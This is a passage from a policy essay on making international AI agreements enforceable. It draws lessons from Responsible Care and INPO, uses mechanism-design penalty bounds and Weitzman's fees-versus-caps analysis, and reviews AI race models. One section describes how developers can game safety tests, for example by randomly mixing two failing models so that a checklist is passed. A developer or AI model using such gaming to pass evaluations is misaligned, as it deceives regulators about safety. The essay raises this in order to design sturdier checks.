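Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own method relies on companies joining the code as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be covered, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use the circumstances of a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. This assumes that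 cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. If it does, the method would probably make the code look better than it was.

A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable non-members, a gap larger than the average plant's annual reduction. A small group of plants improved because of the code, but a much larger group got worse.

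The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 disaster, took a more favorable view of Responsible Care. It cited research that credited the code's success to peer pressure, in which executives of leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings. Given the two statistical studies, this pressure probably did little to reduce toxic emissions. The studies did not measure emergency planning or worker safety, where it may have achieved more. They are also weak evidence about the code's later form, because it did not require outside certification of a company's performance until 2002.

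### Inspection by rivals

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they feared that one careless firm could ruin them all. INPO has no legal authority over its members. It sets objectives but does not prescribe how utilities must meet them, according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by congressional auditors.

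But INPO does send inspectors. The Deepwater Horizon commission described teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, who visited each site every two years. They spent two weeks analysing data from the site, two weeks there and up to two more reviewing their findings. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

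Bad grades also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and interruptions in power. It sees the grades and charges highly rated plants less. It also requires utilities to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and the commission reported that no utility had ever left. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that insurance alone had not been enough. Nuclear operators already had liability cover from a different insurer before the Three Mile Island accident.

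The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further, because plants need its licence to operate. From 1984 INPO complained repeatedly about Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were found asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The Deepwater Horizon commission considered this the moment when the industry learned how much power INPO had.

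The GAO's findings don't fit that account well. NRC staff told GAO auditors that they would use INPO's evaluations in "rare instances" but could not name one. Under NRC rules, inspectors had to read the evaluations but could not base regulatory action on them. One possible explanation is that INPO went well beyond a routine evaluation at Peach Bottom, and that utilities had to report serious safety problems to the NRC anyway. The NRC would then have been mostly a background threat, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in the words of the political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox quote.

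People in the industry often give more credit to the inspections than to the threats. In interviews with Claims Journal (2010) after the oil spill, executives involved with INPO emphasized private criticism by peers and the personal involvement of chief executives. But the criticism has sometimes had serious consequences. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

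### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Safety has improved since INPO began. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Claims Journal reported that reactors had gone from running about 60 per cent of the time to more than 90 per cent. The United States has also had no other accident comparable to Three Mile Island, though this is weak evidence because such accidents were always rare.

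It is much harder to work out how much of this is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could study Responsible Care because many chemical companies stayed out of it. They point out that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare with the members. INPO has this problem, and the government was also changing its own oversight after Three Mile Island. An INPO executive, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

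Utilities also had selfish reasons to follow INPO's advice. The same executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Camacho also describes a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Some of INPO's recommendations may therefore have been worth following without any penalty. The tanker rule is stronger evidence that enforcement can make firms do something expensive, because segregated ballast brought tanker owners no such benefit.

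The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily check, because the evaluations are confidential. INPO told the GAO that publishing them would make utilities defensive and less candid. But the secrecy has also led to fewer public warnings. About 12 times in two years, the NRC chose not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

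INPO probably improved safety, since its inspections were thorough and there is a plausible explanation of how they changed behaviour. But the evidence that it worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

### What separated success from failure

The rules differed in who could detect a breach, who could respond and what the breach then cost.

| Rule | Who could detect a breach | Who could respond | What a breach could cost |
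|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker discharge limits | Patrols at sea, inspectors at loading ports | Often only the flag state | Prosecution, if caught |
| Tanker equipment | Inspectors in any port | The port state | Detention of the ship |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Mainly the company itself | The trade association | Expulsion, in theory |
| INPO | Visiting inspectors | Other utilities, the insurer, the NRC | Embarrassment, higher premiums, closure |

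Detailed instructions do not explain the difference in results. Responsible Care listed more than 100 practices and apparently achieved little, while INPO left utilities to decide how to meet its objectives. Making the harm public was not enough either. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's toxic emissions, but the code did not say what level would count as a breach, and the association never expelled a member for polluting too much. An AI company's pledge to manage its own risks has a similar weakness if only the company can tell whether it has kept the pledge.

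These cases can't show which of the three conditions matters most, because the equipment rule and INPO met all of them. INPO also had other advantages over Responsible Care. King and Lenox note that it covered fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival that spent less. The tanker comparison is more informative because the two rules covered the same ships.

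A rule that is efficient on paper can be the wrong one to choose. The discharge limits targeted the pollution itself and could have prevented nearly all of it more cheaply than new tanks, but negotiators got better compliance by requiring the tanks, which an inspector could see. The drawback is that owners must pay for the equipment even if they would have been careful without it.

INPO could also become less effective if the NRC relies on it too much. The NRC cut back one of its inspection programmes in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work, and Camacho reports that the NRC now plans to reduce inspections at power plants again. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research arguing that the threat of tougher regulation helps keep the industry's self-regulation going.

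New companies may not join. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but as of April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question any cost that doesn't contribute directly to profit and haven't yet seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable. They may reconsider when they need insurance, since insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

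## What must hold for a developer to join an agreement and obey it?

A developer invited into an AI agreement would ask whether it is worth joining, as the reactor companies that have stayed out of INPO are asking about membership there. Once inside, it would have to decide whether to obey when nobody is looking, as tanker captains did on every voyage. Whoever writes the agreement has to influence both decisions while knowing less about the developer's costs, plans and models than the developer does.

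Economists study this kind of problem in mechanism design, which looks for rules that work even though the parties know things the rule-maker does not and act in their own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) introduces it with an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose each writes down a price, and they trade at the halfway point if Peter's is higher. If both were honest, Peter would get the piano whenever he valued it more. But Erika gains by asking for slightly more than her true value, because she will probably still sell and at a better price, and Peter gains by offering slightly less. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then at best they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite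 proved that no other rule achieves larger gains on average while both remain free to walk away.

When negotiators ask a developer how much a safety test costs, the developer has the same reason to exaggerate as Erika. As in the piano sale, private information can make some losses unavoidable, so an agreement can fall short of the ideal without being badly designed. The piano sale had to work for people who were free to refuse and who would follow the rules only if it benefited them. In an AI agreement, these two requirements are called the participation condition and the compliance condition.

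### How large should the penalty be?

Take a single developer that can join and obey, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. Its choice depends on seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of membership | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of obeying | 0.20 |
| G | Extra gain from secretly cheating | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of concealing it | 0.10 |
| F | Penalty | to be found |
| p | Chance of punishing a cheat | 0.50 |
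| q | Chance of punishing an honest member by mistake | 0.06 |

The example comes from an illustration published in August 2026 by an author without formal training in game theory. The author chose the values instead of measuring them, so they are not evidence about real developers, but the arithmetic shows how the quantities interact. The amounts could be in billions of euros.

If staying out counts as zero, the other two payoffs are:

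- Join and obey: V − C − qF
- Join and cheat: V + G − H − pF

The participation condition is that obeying beats staying out, so V − C − qF must be above zero. Rearranged, this puts an upper bound on the penalty:

F < (V − C) / q

The compliance condition is that obeying beats cheating. V drops out of the comparison, because a secret cheat enjoys the benefits of membership too. As long as cheats are more likely to be punished than honest members, this gives a lower bound:

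F > (G + C − H) / (p − q)

In the example, the lower bound on the penalty is 0.45 divided by 0.44, or about 1.02, and the upper bound is 0.28 divided by 0.06, or about 4.67. With a penalty of 1.46, the developer's expected payoff is 0.19 if it obeys and zero if it cheats. With a penalty of 5, mistaken punishment would reduce an honest member's expected payoff by 0.30, which is more than the 0.28 it gains from membership, so the developer would not join.

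The fines in the two-developer game earlier had only a lower bound, because they never fell on a careful developer. The upper bound exists because enforcers make mistakes, and if they make enough of them it drops below the lower bound. Some penalty can satisfy both conditions only if

q / p < (V − C) / (V + G − H)

which is about 0.38 in the example. If enforcers punished an honest member 20 per cent of the time and a cheat 50 per cent of the time, no penalty would work, however carefully the negotiators chose it. The same happens if cheating is tempting enough. Raising G from 0.35 to 3 pushes the lower bound to about 7, well above the upper bound. A developer that expects a secret lead to win it most of the market may think of G in those terms.

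Membership is also worth more when more developers belong. In the example, V is 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers and can verify, so the value of 0.48 assumes a share of 60 per cent. With a penalty of 1.46, joining is worthwhile once the share passes 36 per cent, a tipping point like the one in the Montreal Protocol. A penalty of 4 raises this threshold to 55 per cent, so an agreement that starts with severe penalties needs more founding members than a milder one. If an agreement covers only 30 per cent of capacity, no penalty satisfies both conditions.

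These calculations assume that other developers' behaviour is fixed, but in a race each developer's gain from cheating depends on what its rivals do. The calculations also assume that a developer loses nothing by staying out of the agreement. If it lost 0.50, the upper bound would rise from 4.67 to 13, which is one reason to combine an agreement with access conditions.

### When the penalty has a ceiling

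A penalty inside the bounds may still be too large to collect, for instance because the developer doesn't have the money. Suppose enforcers can collect at most 0.8. Obeying is then worth 0.23 and cheating 0.33, so the developer joins and cheats. To deter cheating without a larger penalty, the chance of punishing a cheat must rise from 0.50 to about 0.62.

Subsidizing compliance could also work. If the other members paid half the cost of compliance, and only for members that complied, C would fall to 0.10 and the lower bound to just under 0.8. The payment would also make joining more attractive. The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries encouraged both joining and compliance in this way.

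The ceiling also limits the economist Gary Becker's famous argument for large fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that inspections use up resources while a fine only moves money around, so a government can save by inspecting less and fining more. Halving the inspections and doubling the fine leaves the average fine for a violation unchanged. But once the fine reaches its ceiling, the government can't raise it further to make up for fewer inspections. Even below the ceiling, the swap is harmless to an honest member of an agreement only if halving the inspections also halves the mistaken findings.

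Polinsky and Shavell give another reason not to set every penalty at the maximum. If dumping a little waste in a river brings the same punishment as dumping a lot, a polluter who has started has no reason to stop. Likewise, if filing a false audit report and starting a forbidden training run both carried the maximum penalty, a developer that had already filed a false report would have little more to lose by starting the run. Smaller penalties for smaller violations avoid this, though they may deter fewer small violations.

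### Why better detection is worth more than a larger penalty

Raising the penalty makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes joining less attractive, because honest members are sometimes punished by mistake. Catching more cheats doesn't have this drawback. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while q stays at 0.06, the lower bound on the penalty falls from 1.02 to about 0.61. The negotiators can then choose a smaller penalty, which makes joining more attractive. Reducing mistaken punishments makes both conditions easier to meet, even if the penalty stays the same.

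Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that, in standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Both mistakes reduce the difference between the expected penalties for cheating and for honesty, which is p − q in the compliance condition. But if developers can refuse an agreement, punishing the innocent also keeps honest developers out. Polinsky and Shavell similarly point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities.

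Enforcers can therefore make things worse if they catch more cheats by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose this raises p from 0.50 to 0.70 but also raises q from 0.06 to 0.30. The lower bound on the penalty is then about 1.13 and the upper bound about 0.93, so no penalty can satisfy both. A better instrument would have raised p without raising q.

The chance of detection, p, also depends on how a developer chooses to cheat, so treating it as a single number is misleading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point of the verification system. If three checks would catch a violation 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time, and a developer can choose which one to try to evade, p is about 0.30. Improving the first check to 99 per cent would not raise p. In the example, a p of 0.30 raises the lower bound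 to almost 1.9.

Detection also depends on a data centre's size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces in public records. If dangerous training comes to need less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of the chips they already monitor but to have increasing trouble finding hidden ones. A penalty that deters secret training today could therefore become too small even if the agreement stays the same.

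### Prices and sanctions

The minimum penalty depends on what the developer gains by cheating, not on how much the cheating harms others. That makes the penalty a sanction in the legal scholar Robert Cooter's sense. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) defines a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden and a price as a payment for doing what is permitted. A fee on each unit of computing power used for training would be a price, while a fine for releasing an untested model would normally be a sanction.

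*The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of Cooter's article published in the journal *Regulation*, explains why people respond differently to prices and sanctions. When an activity has a price, its cost rises gradually, so a small change in the price affects everyone who was close to indifferent. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden. Most people stay well clear of that line, so they hardly respond to a somewhat larger or smaller penalty, but they do respond if officials move the line. Negotiators who rely on sanctions should therefore put more effort into choosing the right line than into fine-tuning the penalty. This assumes that the penalty is already more than adequate for most developers, which is not true of a penalty near the lower bound.

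Cooter bases the choice between prices and prohibitions on what officials can find out. If they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how people ought to behave, they should charge for the harm and let people decide how to act. If they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm, they should forbid the wrong behaviour. For AI, nobody can calculate how much one additional training run adds to the risk of a catastrophe, so a price would be close to a guess. Officials have better grounds for forbidding some specific acts, such as lying to an auditor. On many safety questions, such as how many weeks of testing are enough, officials know neither the harm nor the right amount of care. Cooter recommends comparing which of the two would be easier to learn in these cases.

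*Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter 1999) adds a reason to forbid some harms even when courts assess damages well. If an injurer fully compensates the victims, the law can leave the decision to the injurer, because the victims are no worse off. But no sum of money would make a parent indifferent to the death of a child. For such harms, the law must aim to deter, and the injurer has to lose more than it gained. A disaster that killed many people would be a harm of this kind, so a developer's offer to pay for it would not be a good reason to let the developer take the risk.

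Cooter shows that a court can still set the amount of liability in such cases by working backwards from the care it expects. If the community expects someone to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000, liability of $1 million is just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Like the lower bound above, this figure is the cost of good behaviour divided by a probability, not the value of the child's life.

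### A fee or a fixed limit?

Officials who know roughly how much restraint they want must still choose between charging for each unit of risky activity and capping it. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that with perfect knowledge the choice makes no difference, because for any cap there is a fee that produces the same result. The choice matters when costs are uncertain. With a fee, officials know what developers will pay for another unit of activity but not how much activity they will choose, while with a cap, officials know the amount but not what keeping to it will cost.

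Suppose the thing officials want more of is restraint, and that each additional unit of it costs developers more and benefits society less. Weitzman's expected advantage of a fee over a cap is then approximately

σ² / 2k − bσ² / 2k²

where σ² is the uncertainty about the cost of an additional unit, k is how steeply that cost rises, and b is how steeply the benefit falls. The first term is the saving from flexibility, since under a fee developers do less when restraint proves expensive and more when it proves cheap. The second is the harm from ending up with the wrong amount. The fee is better if k is larger than b, and the cap is better if b is larger.

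Choosing the fee over the quantity can lose much more than it gains. When σ² is 1 and k is 2, the fee is better than the quantity by about 0.13 if b is 1, but worse by 1 if b is 10. Weitzman observed that a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more situations than a badly chosen quantity, so cautious planners will often prefer the quantity.

Benefits fall steeply at a threshold. Weitzman's example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. A little more pollution ruins the river for swimmers if it is just below that level, but makes no difference to them if it is already far above. If AI becomes much more dangerous once models pass a certain level of capability, a fee on developers has the same weakness as a fee on pollution. Developers that find speed more profitable than officials expected will pay the fee and cross the threshold. A cap set below the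 threshold prevents that if they obey it.

This argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Expected harm then rises gradually across the possible locations, even if the actual harm will come all at once, so b is smaller. Officials can still set a low cap to be safe, but they will probably forbid a lot of harmless activity.

Two more of Weitzman's points favour fixed limits for AI. First, a fee shifts restraint to whichever companies can manage it most cheaply, but this advantage is greatest when there are many companies with unrelated costs. Frontier developers are few and use similar technology. Second, a fee requires measuring how much of the activity took place, whereas a limit may need only a pass-or-fail check. Weitzman noted that it would be very hard to measure the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine but fairly easy to make the mine install a particular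 technology. Oil tanker inspectors likewise found it easier to check for the required ballast tanks than to measure how much oil a ship had discharged.

National regulators might choose differently from an international one. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) considers several governments regulating pollution that crosses their borders. Each does best by applying the original rule for choosing between a fee and a cap to its own costs and benefits. A government that ignores the harm abroad could therefore choose a fee when the worldwide harm would justify a cap.

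### Rewarding what tests measure

Everything so far assumes that inspectors can sometimes tell obedience from cheating, but often they can observe only part of what the agreement is meant to achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores. These teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

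Safety tests create the same problem. A developer's safety staff can prepare a model for a known set of tests or search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. If a licence depends on the tests, the developer has a stronger reason to spend staff time on preparation instead of the search, which may raise the model's scores without making it safer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is sometimes best not to reward measured performance at all. Their example is a building contractor who divides a fixed amount of effort between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and doing careful work, which the customer can't. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from careful work. If a careless job is worthless, the customer should pay a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

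That result doesn't carry over to AI developers without changes. The fixed payment works because a contractor with no bonus is happy to divide the effort however the customer likes. The market already rewards an AI developer for speed, so even without safety incentives it isn't indifferent to how it divides its effort. The result also depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If preparing for a test makes the search for unknown dangers easier, for example by giving staff better tools for examining models, rewarding the test encourages both.

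Two other findings by Holmstrom and Milgrom may be more useful. They find that a company can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less rewarding, and that restricting other activities is most useful when the task is hard to measure. This is an argument for prescribing conduct, since a compulsory waiting period before release, for instance, reduces the reward for hurrying without anyone having to measure safety. They also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. By analogy, an agreement could reward one team for its results on standard tests and give another a fixed budget to look for anything the tests missed.

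Tests are noisy even for the things they measure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that allows for this. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and how much it can then earn depends on how its model performs on test data. The regulator sets the terms so that a company can expect to recover the fee if its model is good, but not if it is bad. The design therefore uses the participation condition to keep bad models out as well as to bring good ones in.

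Singh and colleagues tried this on models that tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background and ignoring the bird. The entry fee was 15 and the most a licence could earn was 250. As test results accumulated, a model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum, while the ordinary model never earned back its fee.

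They also prove that this kind of licence can separate good models from bad ones only if no random mixture of bad models counts as good. Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must score above 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 95 and 55, and another scores 55 and 95, so both fail. A company that sends each query to one of them at random will average 75 on each test and pass, without having improved either model. The regulator can prevent this by requiring an average above 80 across the two tests, since no mixture of failing models can exceed that, but it would then reject an honest company whose single model scored 78 on both.

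## Which changes in payoffs would remove the incentive to race?

The conditions for joining and obeying an agreement took rivals' behaviour as given. Researchers instead use formal models of AI races to try to work out how developers respond to one another, and which payoffs an agreement would have to change to slow everyone down. They still build on a short paper from 2013.

### Winning, losing and skimping on safety

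*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

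Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. In return, it accepts an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

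| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

An agreement could therefore reduce the danger by merging teams or making it less painful to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses almost the same payoffs for two countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so a smaller winner's advantage, W, gives it less reason to sacrifice safety.

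Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or each other's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, either kind of knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

This apparent argument against transparency depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion when they let firms observe and respond to each other. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can break a mutual slowdown and build a lead before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Their assumption better fits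 today's developers, who repeatedly release models and react to each other's releases. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

### Does fear of catastrophe slow anyone down?

It seems natural that developers would slow down if a disaster would ruin the winner along with everyone else. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the players divide a prize, V, of which the follower gets a share, S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

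- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the follower gets none of the prize.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 200 | Catastrophe costs each player 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −60 | −960 |
| Follower | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 40 | 40 |

The leader expects a loss in both cases but still does better than the follower by 40. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change this gap, because the same expected loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out. When the catastrophe causes a loss of 200, a player will deploy first for any prize above 20, although deployment is profitable only above 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

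Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. The advantage of leading then rises from 40 to 60 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, and to 240 if the loss would be 2,000. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their progress by claiming to be safer or more responsible than the alternatives.

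The result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, Tan's benchmark for whether deployment is profitable. A player sure that its rival will wait prefers the 0 from waiting to the −60 from deploying, so it waits too. The example therefore has two stable outcomes, like the stag hunt: both players wait or both deploy. A worse catastrophe makes waiting together more attractive relative to deploying. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND model found stable cooperation when the danger exceeded the advantage of moving first, but replies that the model describes a choice made before the race has begun. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution as long as it showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy.

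Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger can stop a race, while Tan finds that no amount can. The results differ because a leader that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lower the risk for both firms, whereas a player that waits in Tan's model only lets its rival deploy. Tan's assumption is plausible for a developer acting alone today, since several competitors are close behind. It is much less plausible under an agreement that covers every developer able to deploy and lets them check on each other.

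### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a charge that doesn't cancel out because only the leader can incur it. Before deploying its AI, the leader would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose that money if the AI was unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 80 has an expected cost of 40, which removes the advantage of leading.

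Tan shows that the deposit must be larger, at 2D (400 in the example), to make the leader wait until deployment benefits the two players together. Both players' losses in a catastrophe add up to 2D, and the leader's own share of that loss does not deter it from deploying, so the deposit has to cover the whole amount. Nobody would then deploy for a prize below 420.

Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more practical for disasters that people would survive, and smaller deposits still discourage early deployment. But a player that expects total dominance may decide the deposit is worth paying.

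The trigger has another problem. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit if the AI turns out to be unsafe. But nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so under the proposed rule the leader loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula describes this rule correctly only if certifiers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If they can't, developers will obtain certificates and keep racing.

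Tan's second proposal is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40 per cent removes the advantage of leading. The idea comes from the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits with society. Paying the rival would slow the race more effectively than paying the public, because it makes following more attractive as well as making leading less attractive. The leader would have to give the public 80 per cent to achieve the same effect.

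The follower's share must be about 48 per cent to prevent deployment for any prize below 420. At 50 per cent, neither player would want to go first even with a perfectly safe system, because only the leader bears the cost of deployment. Tan thinks some excess delay is worth accepting, because losses from delay are recoverable and losses from a catastrophe may not be.

Both proposals respond to a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Several developers sell competing models today, but they may expect one winner to take nearly all of a later market. Prize sharing would be hardest to enforce in that case, because a winner as dominant as Tan imagines could refuse to pay. Refusing would be harder for a company than for a state, as long as courts still had power over the company.

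### How much of the race is due to the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of racing: arriving earlier gives a lab a better chance of winning the prize, and each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the others. In the paper's model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

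Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. The reduction is measured in hundredths of accumulated hazard, which are close to percentage points when the risk is small. Under a single rule for all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 would be enough to justify the month. A lab deciding alone requires about 8.3. Of this, 0.25 compensates for receiving profits later, 0.5 arises because the lab counts only its own share of the danger, and 7.5 comes from the chance to take the prize from its rivals.

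| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | About 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| One speed rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize achieves most of what a common speed rule would. However, the two causes reinforce each other, so the share of the difference in risk attributed to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

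The numbers also depend on how Gan set up the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then made the contest just strong enough for labs to spend half their computing power on capability research. This choice partly builds in the finding that the prize matters so much, and nobody has measured whether real developers respond to the prize this strongly.

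The comparisons between policies are more useful. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals only cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three labs. If every lab must raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common speed rule to that safety requirement lowers the risk to 4 per cent.

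In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also considers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of people misusing the published findings.

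### Could a fee make cooperation pay for safety?

Deposits and speed rules need someone with the power to impose them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, looks for an arrangement that labs would join voluntarily. (A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others.) A matchmaker would help pairs of labs share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. It would charge the labs a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Tan's terms, this research raises π until the suicide region disappears.

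Suppose sharing resources would add 20 to the combined value of two labs. If a matchmaker charges 6 to arrange the deal, each lab gains 7. If arranging it themselves would cost 12, each would gain only 4. Once they have met, they could avoid the fee on the next deal and save 3 each. But the matchmaker would exclude them if it found out, and with one deal per period and a discount factor of 0.9, the deals they would miss are worth 63 to each lab.

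Participation looks easy to secure here because the calculation counts only a lab's own gains. But the deal also strengthens its rival, which matters a great deal if the leader takes nearly everything. Kapelko's assumption is therefore hard to reconcile with the winner-takes-all race the proposal is meant to calm.

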